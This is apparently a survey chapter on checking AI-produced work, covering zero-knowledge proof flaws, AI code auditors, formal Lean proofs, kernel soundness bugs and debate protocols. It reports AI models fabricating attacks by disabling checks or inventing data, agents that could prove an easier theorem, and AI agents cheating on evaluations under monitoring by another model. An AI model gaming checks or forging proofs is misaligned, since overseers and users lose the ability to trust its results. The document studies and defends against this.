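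The companies' statement names no curve, and neither White nor CoinLab reports any link between their findings and the Foundation's warning.

Accounts of the money at risk differ somewhat, probably because they count different pools or use different prices.

| Service | White | CoinLab, citing The Block |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | $491 million | $444 million |
| Railgun | $87 million | about $100 million |
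| Privacy Pools | $9 million | not stated |

Some of the affected applications can replace their verifiers after a vote, but Tornado Cash's contracts are permanent. In the first three hours after the warning, its users withdrew about $7.4 million, less than 2% of the total.

Cryptographers had known for years that BN254 was weaker than its designers intended. Many software libraries adopted it as a 128-bit curve, but its pairing lets an attacker turn the problem of breaking it into one with faster known solutions, and researchers improved those solutions in 2016. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft internet specification, estimates that BN254 provides no more than 100 bits of security. *BN254 security level*, an audit note by the security company Zellic, estimates about 102 bits and reported no direct risk at the time.

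At 100 bits of security, an attack would take about 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which would cost about $3 quadrillion if each step cost as much as a hash did in 2020. Yet Drake sees a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it holds. At the same price per step, an attack costing under $444 million would have to take fewer than about 2<sup>77</sup> steps. For the attack Drake describes to be possible, BN254 would therefore need to have over 20 bits less security than the published figures.

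Outsiders cannot check this, because the Foundation has not explained the weakness or what an attack would cost. CoinLab found no report of an actual attack. The Foundation has good reason to withhold the details while users still have money in the contracts, but this means users have to rely on the researchers' judgement without any evidence of their own. Withdrawing still seems sensible, since it costs little compared with losing the whole deposit.

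### When the prover is the better mathematician

Designers of an argument system estimate how long the best known attack would take, then choose parameters that make that attack infeasible. A prover with a better attack than any the designers knew about could forge proofs that the verifier couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

This has always been possible in principle, but designers could reasonably assume that a cloud provider trying to save money had no secret breakthrough in mathematics. That assumption is harder to defend when the prover is an advanced AI system, or a company that has one. Anthropic and OpenAI now know of weaknesses that most verifiers don't know about, and they run models whose replies customers may want to check. Nothing suggests that either company would forge a proof, but a customer can't tell from the public record whether a given proof system depends on the mathematics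 the companies have weakened.

A more capable prover still has limits. Claude Mythos Preview also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Some attacks also need enormous computing power, which a model inside a closely watched data centre would struggle to use unnoticed.

Verifiers can also use AI models to test the assumptions they rely on. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports this testing and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser helped introduce interactive proofs in 1985 and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Testing protects the verifier only if the verifier's models are about as capable as the prover and report what they find.

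### Larger parameters, hashes and live checks

Goldwasser recommends choosing parameters large enough to withstand AI-assisted attacks. The usual replacement for BN254 is a larger curve, BLS12-381, which Zcash adopted years ago. *Why BN254, and when to switch off it*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that BLS12-381's pairings are about 50% slower than BN254's and its points 50% larger.

Larger parameters work well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. If breaking a *b*-bit key takes 2<sup>*b*/2</sup> steps, doubling a 128-bit key raises the work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>128</sup>. If it takes *b*<sup>10</sup> steps, doubling the key makes the attack take only 1,024 times as long. A larger elliptic curve may also share the smaller one's weakness. The computers that approve Ethereum's blocks sign their votes using the curve BLS12-381, and Halvorsen (2026) reports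 in *Buterin* that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers the cryptography they use comfortably safe.

Replacing a blockchain's cryptography before anyone can break it protects the blockchain, because a forger has to act while the verifier still accepts the old kind of proof. An eavesdropper, by contrast, can store encrypted messages today and read them after a future breakthrough. Proofs that a customer keeps as evidence are more vulnerable. If a court examines one ten years later, it will need a reliable record that the proof existed before anyone could have forged it.

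Another option is to stop using elliptic curves. The post-quantum systems that governments and businesses are adopting rely heavily on *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that hash functions give an AI model fewer patterns to exploit than these lattices do, and that systems should be able to switch algorithms without being rebuilt. Ben-Sasson co-invented the STARK, a hash-based proof system, and runs StarkWare, which sells products based on it.

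Anthropic published an AI-assisted attack on some structured lattices on 30 November 2026. Goldwasser notes that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten current systems. Ben-Sasson's preference for hashes is plausible, but it applies less well to the special hash functions that many proof systems use. Designers built these functions from a few simple equations to reduce the computation needed to prove them, and that gives an attacker more structure to work with.

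Hash-based systems also depend on the Fiat–Shamir transform. A live verifier that picks fresh random numbers avoids that dependence. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol* gives guarantees only for this case, not for the hashed version. The numbers must be unpredictable, since a capable prover might be able to predict the output of a weak random number generator.

However, a live check convinces only the verifier who takes part. Someone who reads the record later cannot tell whether the questions were random or the two parties agreed on them beforehand. A public source of random numbers, like the outside service in Lim and Yong's design, would partly solve this, but everyone would then have to trust that source.

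Live checks avoid all cryptographic assumptions only when the verifier can evaluate the final polynomial itself. A customer could do this for a model with public weights after reading all the weights once. If the weights are secret, the provider has to commit to them, and the customer again depends on the provider being unable to break the commitment.

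## How the checkers themselves are checked

The flaws in Orchard and Starknet were ordinary mistakes in a circuit and a verifier, which stronger cryptography would not have prevented. To find such mistakes, developers pay people to read the code, run automated tools and AI models on it, or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. A mathematical proof can give the most assurance, because it covers ways of cheating that nobody thought to try. But the proof applies to a description of the code, and someone still has to check that the description matches the code people run.

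### The 2021 audit of Orchard

Before Orchard opened, its developer, Electric Coin Co., hired two firms to review it. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) describes the review by one of them, the security company NCC Group. The three consultants studied the specification from March 2021 and the code from June, when some of it was still changing. They reported no serious problem. The worst of their three findings, rated medium, was that wallet software accepted malformed addresses.

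The flaw that Hornby found in 2026 was probably outside the scope of the consultants' review. The review's summary lists the Orchard code "with the exception of the 'circuit' part". An appendix describes the scope more broadly, as the whole Orchard package, but the only circuit code it names computes a hash function. Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026) places the flaw in a library called halo2_gadgets, which neither passage lists. The consultants may never have looked at the faulty code, so their clean report is weak evidence about whether a careful reader would have noticed the missing equation.

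The other firm, QEDIT, reviewed the Halo 2 proof system, the Orchard protocol, and the hash functions and commitments it relies on. That may have brought its reviewers closer to the flaw, but they did not report it either. Electric Coin Co.'s *NU5 security assessments complete* announced that neither audit had found serious or critical issues. A user who heard only that result could not have known that NCC Group's list excluded the circuit.

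Audits since then have had limits too. In June 2026, two zkSecurity consultants had one week to review the repaired circuit, so they concentrated on the parts most likely to contain a flaw. At the client's direction, they left out the library's circuits for the hash function SHA-256. Orchard does not use those circuits, but zkSecurity warns that they contain serious soundness flaws, which matters to anyone else who builds on the library. An audit also covers only one version of the code, and Starknet's developers introduced their flaw about eleven months after an audit.

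### What AI auditors found in CIRCL and OpenVM

Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the Orchard flaw. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, Schneier describes the discovery as "fast enough to be embarrassing". zkSecurity has tested both general models and its own AI auditor, zkao, on other cryptographic code. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 1* that models given written guidance by zkSecurity's experts found seven flaws in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare.

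| Flaw in CIRCL | Found by | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding error when dividing an RSA key among several holders | Opus 4.6 | Critical | Low |
| Proof whose security level the prover can choose | Opus 4.6 | High | Low |
| Combined signature check that allows repeated messages | Opus 4.6 | Medium | High |
| Proof check that confuses positive and negative numbers | Opus 4.6 | High | Low |
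| Check on a shared key that some inputs bypass | GPT-5.3 | Medium | Medium (already reported) |
| 64-bit numbers too small for a step in the same RSA code | Opus 4.6 | High | Medium |
| Encryption that fails to restrict who can read a message | zkao | Critical | Critical |

In the first of these, the code calculated powers with floating-point numbers, which represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>. With 100 key holders, the code might need to calculate 100<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>52</sup>, and would then give the holders the wrong shares of the key. The model rated the bug critical, but Cloudflare rated it low because it was unlikely to happen.

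The AI's severity ratings matched Cloudflare's for only two of the seven flaws. If we take Cloudflare's ratings as correct, the AI rated four flaws too high and one too low. A reviewer with time for only the "high" and "critical" reports would have skipped the signature flaw, which Cloudflare considered the second most serious. The models also produced many other candidate flaws. People at zkSecurity had to decide which were real and exploitable, then simplify the demonstrations and report the flaws to Cloudflare.

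A newer model did not always help. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes searching the zkVM OpenVM for flaws with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, then again with their successors, Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4. The models labelled several findings high or critical, but none of them was exploitable. zkSecurity suspects that a zkVM's parts depend on one another too closely for this kind of search. An AI agent that reads one part at a time may correctly judge each part safe and still miss a flaw in how they fit together.

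zkao then searched the same code for more than nine and a half hours and found a critical flaw in a library for checking pairings, the elliptic-curve operation that Groth16 verifiers use. The library computes a number *f* and has to confirm that raising *f* to a certain enormous power gives 1. To avoid that calculation, it asks the prover for two hints, *c* and *u*, and checks that *f* · *u* = *c*<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is a fixed exponent. This works only if *u* belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the library never checked that it did. A dishonest prover could choose *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*, which makes both sides equal to 1 whatever *f* is.

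A program that used this library inside OpenVM to verify Groth16 proofs would have accepted false ones, even though OpenVM's own proof system was sound. The fix added three short equality checks.

zkSecurity sells zkao, and its experiment doesn't separate the benefit of zkao's design from that of a long search. It does show that a clean result from one AI search can change when someone searches differently.

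zkSecurity also tried to automate the sorting of findings by asking a model to write a working attack for each flaw it reported. The model often produced attacks that appeared to succeed against flaws that did not exist. Some altered helper functions, disabled checks or invented the data they needed. Examining these attacks took people longer than judging the original reports.

The attack on Starknet's proof system was better evidence. Sun reports that the AI auditor modified only the prover, which then produced a proof of an incorrect multiplication. Starknet's unmodified verifiers accepted it. A demonstration by an AI system is much more convincing when the system cannot change the program that checks it.

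### Running one program on several zkVMs

A simpler automated method, *differential testing*, is to run the same program on several systems and look for disagreements. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that does this for zkVMs, most of which follow a public standard called RISC-V. The tool found seven flaws in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Three were completeness flaws, which made some valid programs impossible to prove. In the other four, the zkVM ran a program incorrectly, but a later step stopped it from producing a proof that the verifier would accept.

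One completeness flaw involved a storage location that RISC-V fixes at zero. A program may add 7 and 3 and write the result there, and the processor should discard the 10. In SP1 and Pico, one part of the circuit computed 10 and another required the location to hold 0, so no trace could satisfy both. If Ethereum required a proof for every block, an attacker could stall the network by writing a transaction whose processing triggers a completeness flaw, because the block would be valid but impossible to prove.

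Three zkVMs (SP1, Pico and OpenVM) shared another mistake. RISC-V requires a processor to stop with an error when a program jumps to certain invalid addresses, but all three kept running. zkvmBlast can detect a mistake that several zkVMs share because it also runs the programs on Spike, a simulator it uses as the correct reference.

All these comparisons use honest runs, so they cannot reveal that a verifier accepts false proofs. zkvmBlast therefore has a second mode that changes one value in the prover's trace and gives the resulting proof to an unmodified verifier. This mode rediscovered a known soundness flaw in the zkVM RISC Zero, which confirmed that the method can work, but it found no new ones. It would probably have missed Orchard's flaw, because a false trace there needed several changes that compensated for one another.

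### What a clean result shows

After Hornby's discovery, an audit of Zcash with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found no other serious flaws. How much this should reassure users depends on how often the model would find such a flaw if one existed, which a clean audit does not measure.

Tests on known flaws give a rough idea of how well a checker works. In the same publication that covers zkvmBlast, zkSecurity reports that AI models using its circom-auditor instructions found up to 66 of 70 known flaws when given the faulty circuits directly, and up to 40 of 56 when they had to search whole projects.

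Suppose an auditor misses 16 of 56 flaws, or 29%, and the code had a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw before the audit. If the auditor finds nothing, that chance falls to about 22%. A second search that finds nothing would lower it to about 8% if the two searches missed flaws independently, but two runs of the same model will tend to miss the same flaws. The real miss rate may also be higher than 29%, because models may have seen published flaws in training.

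Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* discusses another way to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The searches have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 should remain. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both searches find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones, they will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Category Labs urges caution with such arguments. In its own trials, formal verification found flaws that leading AI models had missed.

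### Proving that a circuit is complete

Formal verification means writing a specification in a precise language and proving that the code satisfies it. For a circuit, the main theorem is that every trace satisfying the equations also satisfies the specification. This covers traces from dishonest provers, which ordinary tests leave out. If the circuit lacks an equation the specification needs, the theorem is false, and a proof assistant such as Lean will not accept a proof of it.

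Attempts to write these proofs have exposed mistakes. StarkWare (2026) used Lean to show that no equation was missing from its older proof system, and found small bugs in other code while trying to prove that code correct. Veridise's *ZKsync Airbender Security* describes a review that combined automated proofs with testing, verified 21 of the 26 circuits in a zkVM, and found three critical soundness flaws.

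A system can still have a flaw just outside what someone proved about it. Succinct and Nethermind proved that the core of SP1 Hypercube was sound but did not try to prove that it was complete, and according to zkSecurity, a valid jump instruction could not be proved. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) describes three bugs in the code that generated random challenges for a formally verified circuit. One let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input.

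Developers can extend the proof to more of the system. Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) reports a formal proof about the verifier that ZKsync runs on Ethereum, and Nethermind calls the proof the first of its kind. But even verified code may have bugs. Symbolic Software (2026) says it found three in the verified code of the cryptographic library libcrux, after the library's developer, Cryspen, had written that nobody had found any there. This is Symbolic Software's account, and the two companies were already in a public dispute.

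### The Lean proofs of Orchard

A Lean description of Orchard's cryptography was online by early May 2026, a few weeks before Hornby found the flaw. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by oxarbitrage, uses this description to prove theorems about everything from the elliptic curves to pieces of the circuit. One theorem covers the operation that contained Orchard's flaw, which multiplies a point by a secret number one binary digit at a time. It states that a circuit for this operation gives the correct result.

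The theorem is about a model of the circuit, so it can be true even though the deployed circuit was faulty. oxarbitrage describes no automatic link between that model and the Rust code that Zcash runs. The flaw was possible because the Rust code had separate copies of a point, and a model that uses one point throughout has no such copies.

oxarbitrage also proved that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same nullifier key, they have the same note commitment, the value that represents a note in the protocol. The post calls this a formal proof of double-spend prevention. But an attacker exploiting Orchard's flaw would have given one note several nullifiers by using several false keys. The theorem assumes a single key, and it does not stop one note from having two nullifiers. oxarbitrage's theorem about encryption takes as given the relation between address and viewing key that, as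 QuillAudits explains, the circuit was supposed to prove.

Software could have linked the circuit's code to a proof about it. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) describes Halva, a tool that extracts equations from circuits written with Halo 2, the framework Orchard uses, and translates them into Lean. An equation missing from the Rust code would also be missing from the Lean version, so an attempt to prove that the address check worked should have failed.

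In June 2026, zkSecurity proved in Lean that the whole repaired Orchard circuit was sound and complete. The proof assumed one mathematical fact, the number of points on the elliptic curve. zkSecurity acknowledged that the circuit had been translated by hand with help from AI models, and that no software had confirmed that the translation matched the Rust code. It also acknowledged that people had reviewed the main specification but had not written or reviewed all the specifications of the circuit's smaller parts.

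An AI-written translation of Sinsemilla, a hash function used in Orchard, hid a flaw in the Rust circuit. Sinsemilla should return a fixed point when its input is empty, but the circuit lets a dishonest prover return a different one. A soundness theorem covering empty inputs would therefore be false. The translation excluded them by requiring the input to have length *n* + 1, where *n* can be zero or more, and Lean accepted the resulting proof.

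This did not endanger Orchard, which never hashes an empty input. But the flaw could have affected a developer who trusted the theorem and used the circuit elsewhere. zkSecurity knew about the flaw because zkao had flagged it in the original code. zkSecurity thought its method would very likely have exposed any flaw affecting Orchard as a whole, and began work on removing both limits.

The later verification for Ironwood was much larger, with three teams working for more than a month and proving over 2,700 theorems in Lean. The number of theorems is a poor measure of coverage, since a theorem about only non-empty inputs adds as much to the total as one about all inputs. zkSecurity's *ZK/SEC Quarterly* (2026) points out that Lean cannot check whether people chose the right theorems and assumptions, or whether the model matches the real software. Formal proofs of this kind usually assume that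 the underlying cryptography is secure. For example, oxarbitrage assumed that nobody can find two inputs with the same Poseidon hash.

zkSecurity therefore spent three weeks auditing the Ironwood verification itself. zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* dates the resulting report to 4 September 2026, more than five weeks after Ironwood opened to users' money.

### Who checks the AI that writes the proof

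AI models now write many of these proofs. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used existing tools to convert Rust code into Lean and two AI systems to prove theorems about it. They argue that the AI systems cannot compromise soundness, because Lean's kernel, its small core program, checks every proof. This is true of the proofs if the kernel is correct. But checking the proofs does not protect against errors in the theorem or the model of the code if an AI system also writes either of them, as happened with Sinsemilla.

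Axiom (2026), the company that develops OpenVM, separates these jobs. People review the specification and the process that extracts the circuit from the code, and an AI agent then writes the proofs. The agent might satisfy the check by proving something easier, so a program called the Lean comparator confirms that the agent has not changed the theorem. People no longer have to read the proofs, which may be very long, but they must understand exactly what each theorem states.

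AI models have also begun to write the verification tools. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, describes a wave of new *model checkers*, programs that search a design's possible states for one that breaks a rule. Early in 2026, Konnov and colleagues were still finding difficult bugs in two established checkers, TLC and Apalache. They built a tool that generates random designs, runs both checkers on them and reports any disagreement. It can test the AI-written checkers in the same way. Other researchers recommend writing new checkers in Lean, so that programmers can prove them correct. The ones Konnov lists are in other languages, and one runs on graphics cards, which Lean may not be able to handle.

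## AI results that come with a mechanical check

A formal proof about a circuit helps show that a program ran faithfully. For some questions, mostly in mathematics, a verifier can also check that the answer itself is correct, no matter who produced it, with far less work than it took to find the answer.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is information that makes an answer easy to check. Finding out that 8,051 is not prime may take many attempts at division, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can check this by multiplying them.

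In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a certificate for a much harder question, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs, and the conjecture says that the same is then true of any two different inputs, however far apart.

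*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives a map for which this is false. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The only other check is that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which is routine algebra.

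Finding the map was far harder. Tao notes that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,299 coefficients that must all vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed for this reason. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

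The certificate settles the question in three or more dimensions but leaves it open in two. It can be short because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, whereas proving such a claim usually means covering infinitely many cases.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement is that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for whole numbers *m* and *n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof sets *k* = *m* + *n* and cites the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The proof assistant confirms that the rule exists, that it fits this case, and that the result matches the statement.

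*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writing every step by hand would be tedious, so in Lean the user can give a short command and a search program fills in the steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks them. The search program can be large and full of mistakes, or an AI model can replace it, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule.

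The kernel accepts some statements, called *axioms*, without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are ordinary mathematical assumptions, for example that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection. But an author can declare new axioms, and a dishonest author could declare the desired theorem itself as one. Readers can check for this by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. The list also shows gaps in the proof.

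People still have to read the formal statement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has many consequences for prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which fits on one line. In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A reader has to know that 1 is mentioned because the usual zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

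The proof has 17 million lines, and nobody had to read them to know that it is correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, on four grounds:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, so Alpöge's library could not have passed off a different theorem under the same name.
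- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program could interfere with the check. The checkers therefore worked on an exported copy, which contains only the proof's steps.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Three large AI-made proofs show roughly how the work divides. The figures come from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and Sutherland. The figure for Alpöge's months of work comes from Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

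| Result | Finding or writing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (a known proof, rewritten in Lean) | 11 days, by a team of Claude agents | 5 hours 52 minutes for a full build on 96 cores |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | about 88 hours, by about 10,000 agents | 17 hours, including writing the Lean version |
| Riemann hypothesis | months, by Alpöge and Claude | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads with the fastest checker, or 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads with another |

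The checking times measure different things. A full build reruns all the search commands, while the two Riemann times cover only checking steps already exported. Most of the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes was probably spent translating the proof into Lean.

These proofs are not succinct in the cryptographic sense, because the checker has to read every step. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 GB, and even the fastest checker needs about 50 GB of memory. Checking it is still little work compared with human refereeing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Andrew Wiles's first proof, in 1993, had a serious gap, which a reviewer's question exposed two months into the checking. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

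The check shows that the proof is correct but doesn't explain it, and mathematicians don't yet understand it. Alpöge released no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. That draft was written for people, but it seems to be wrong, since readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

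### Bugs in the kernel

For years, few serious bugs turned up in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them.

Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept any theorem. Such programs already had simpler ways to cheat, and checking an exported proof separately was still safe.

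The next bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was false and relied on a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report on 28 July.

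The recommended separate check used nanoda, an independent checker that did not have this bug, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that nanoda also accepted the false proof. Release notes from Lean (2026) explain that Kumar had used a second, unrelated bug in nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs give good protection against an accidental error, which is unlikely to trigger both, but less protection against a prover who searches for bugs, because a single proof can exploit one in each.

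Lean's developers responded by supporting more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and something still has to check con-leche's own proof. Con-leche's check of the Riemann proof was the fastest. An older version could not check the proof because it did not support one of the definitions, a failure of completeness that does not affect soundness.

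Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The known false proofs were demonstrations, and none of the sources reports a real result that depended on one of these bugs.

Reading the list of axioms catches another kind of false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function returned an empty text under Lean's definition but the whole text when compiled. An author could use both results to prove that an empty text was not empty, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. The false proof of Fermat's theorem was a few lines long, and its list of axioms included a fourth one, that the compiler's results can be trusted.

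### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A mistranslated statement is harder to detect because every checker will accept a valid proof of it. For example, Lean's subtraction for non-negative whole numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, so someone who writes *a* − *b* = 0 to mean "*a* equals *b*" also allows every case where *a* is smaller than *b*.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, warns readers to test what such code proves before relying on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary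 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who see the code may assume it covers the main result. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same gap on a small scale, in a personal website with 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

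False statements in the middle of a proof do much less damage. While working on Fermat's theorem, Claude agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements and caught several that were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove it, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof. An intermediate theorem can still mislead someone who reuses it. The project's documentation warns that its versions of several famous theorems are restricted and should not be cited as the general results.

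People can disagree about whether a problem is the right one even when it has been translated accurately into Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the official prize problem offers four statements, any of which would settle it if proved. In two, the motion always stays smooth, and in the other two, it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents proved both breakdown statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the prize's criteria, and treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt. The official text allows such a force, so the objection is about whether the official problem is the right one, which Lean cannot decide.

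### Why tests are weaker

Programmers usually test software by running it on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Such tests, like random checks of a model's run, will probably miss a rare failure, whereas a formal proof covers every input.

Tests are also easier to game. Some programs recognise test inputs and return stored answers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes another method called *solution contamination*, in which an AI agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks.

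UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, measures how often AI models cheat on its tests without being prompted to. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit.

Another AI model checks the record of each run for violations. It may miss some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but its review tool may also have missed some.

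A proof assistant doesn't need this kind of monitor. Its kernel checks only the finished proof, so whether the agent was trying to cheat makes no difference.

### Which AI work can be checked this way

Results are easiest to check when they come with a certificate, such as a counterexample, the factors of a number or a key that decrypts a message. Some certificates cover only part of the claim. For example, anyone can measure the length of a proposed delivery route, but it is much harder to show that no shorter route exists.

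Theorems come next, provided someone has defined the relevant concepts in a formal language. Translating proofs into that language used to be the main obstacle. The Fermat project, for example, was expected to take people years. The Navier–Stokes translation took 17 hours, which suggests that AI models have removed much of this obstacle, though people still have to read the final statement.

Some software has formal proofs too. Lean (2026) gives the example of SampCert, which provides verified code for *differential privacy*, a way of adding random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify. A compression program could be proved to restore every file exactly when decompressing it, yet never make a file smaller. A researcher found that one verified program could be made to crash, which no specification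 had ruled out, and also found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

Most software that AI models write has only tests to check it. A prediction about a drug or the economy can be checked only by running an experiment or waiting, both of which are slow and expensive. Research plans, summaries of evidence and medical advice still have no formal definition of a correct answer that a proof assistant could use.

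## Interactive-proof protocols for AI answers that need human judgement

People can often judge small parts of a research plan or a piece of medical advice. A doctor, for example, can say whether a study applies to a particular patient. Since 2018, researchers have designed protocols in which AI systems reduce a large question to small ones, and a person answers only a few of them.

These protocols treat the person as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the verifier can query but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. An AI system may be able to predict most of the person's answers, but the verifier cannot trust those predictions and has to query the person. Human answers are slow and expensive, so a good protocol needs few of them.

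### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both systems by having them play each other many times.

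Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the reply most likely to win, so the judge does not need to think of either point or hear every argument for both places.

A debate can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and the two numbers must add up to 26. If she gives the true figure of 15 for the lower half, she has to claim 11 for the upper half, which has only 10. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half, and Alice must split that claim in the same way. After a few more rounds she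 is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 87 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 87 by 3. Disputes between servers are settled by the same bisection. A dispute over the number of primes below 2<sup>100</sup> would take about a hundred rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge has only modest computing time. If *H* is the judge's decision, the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

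∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

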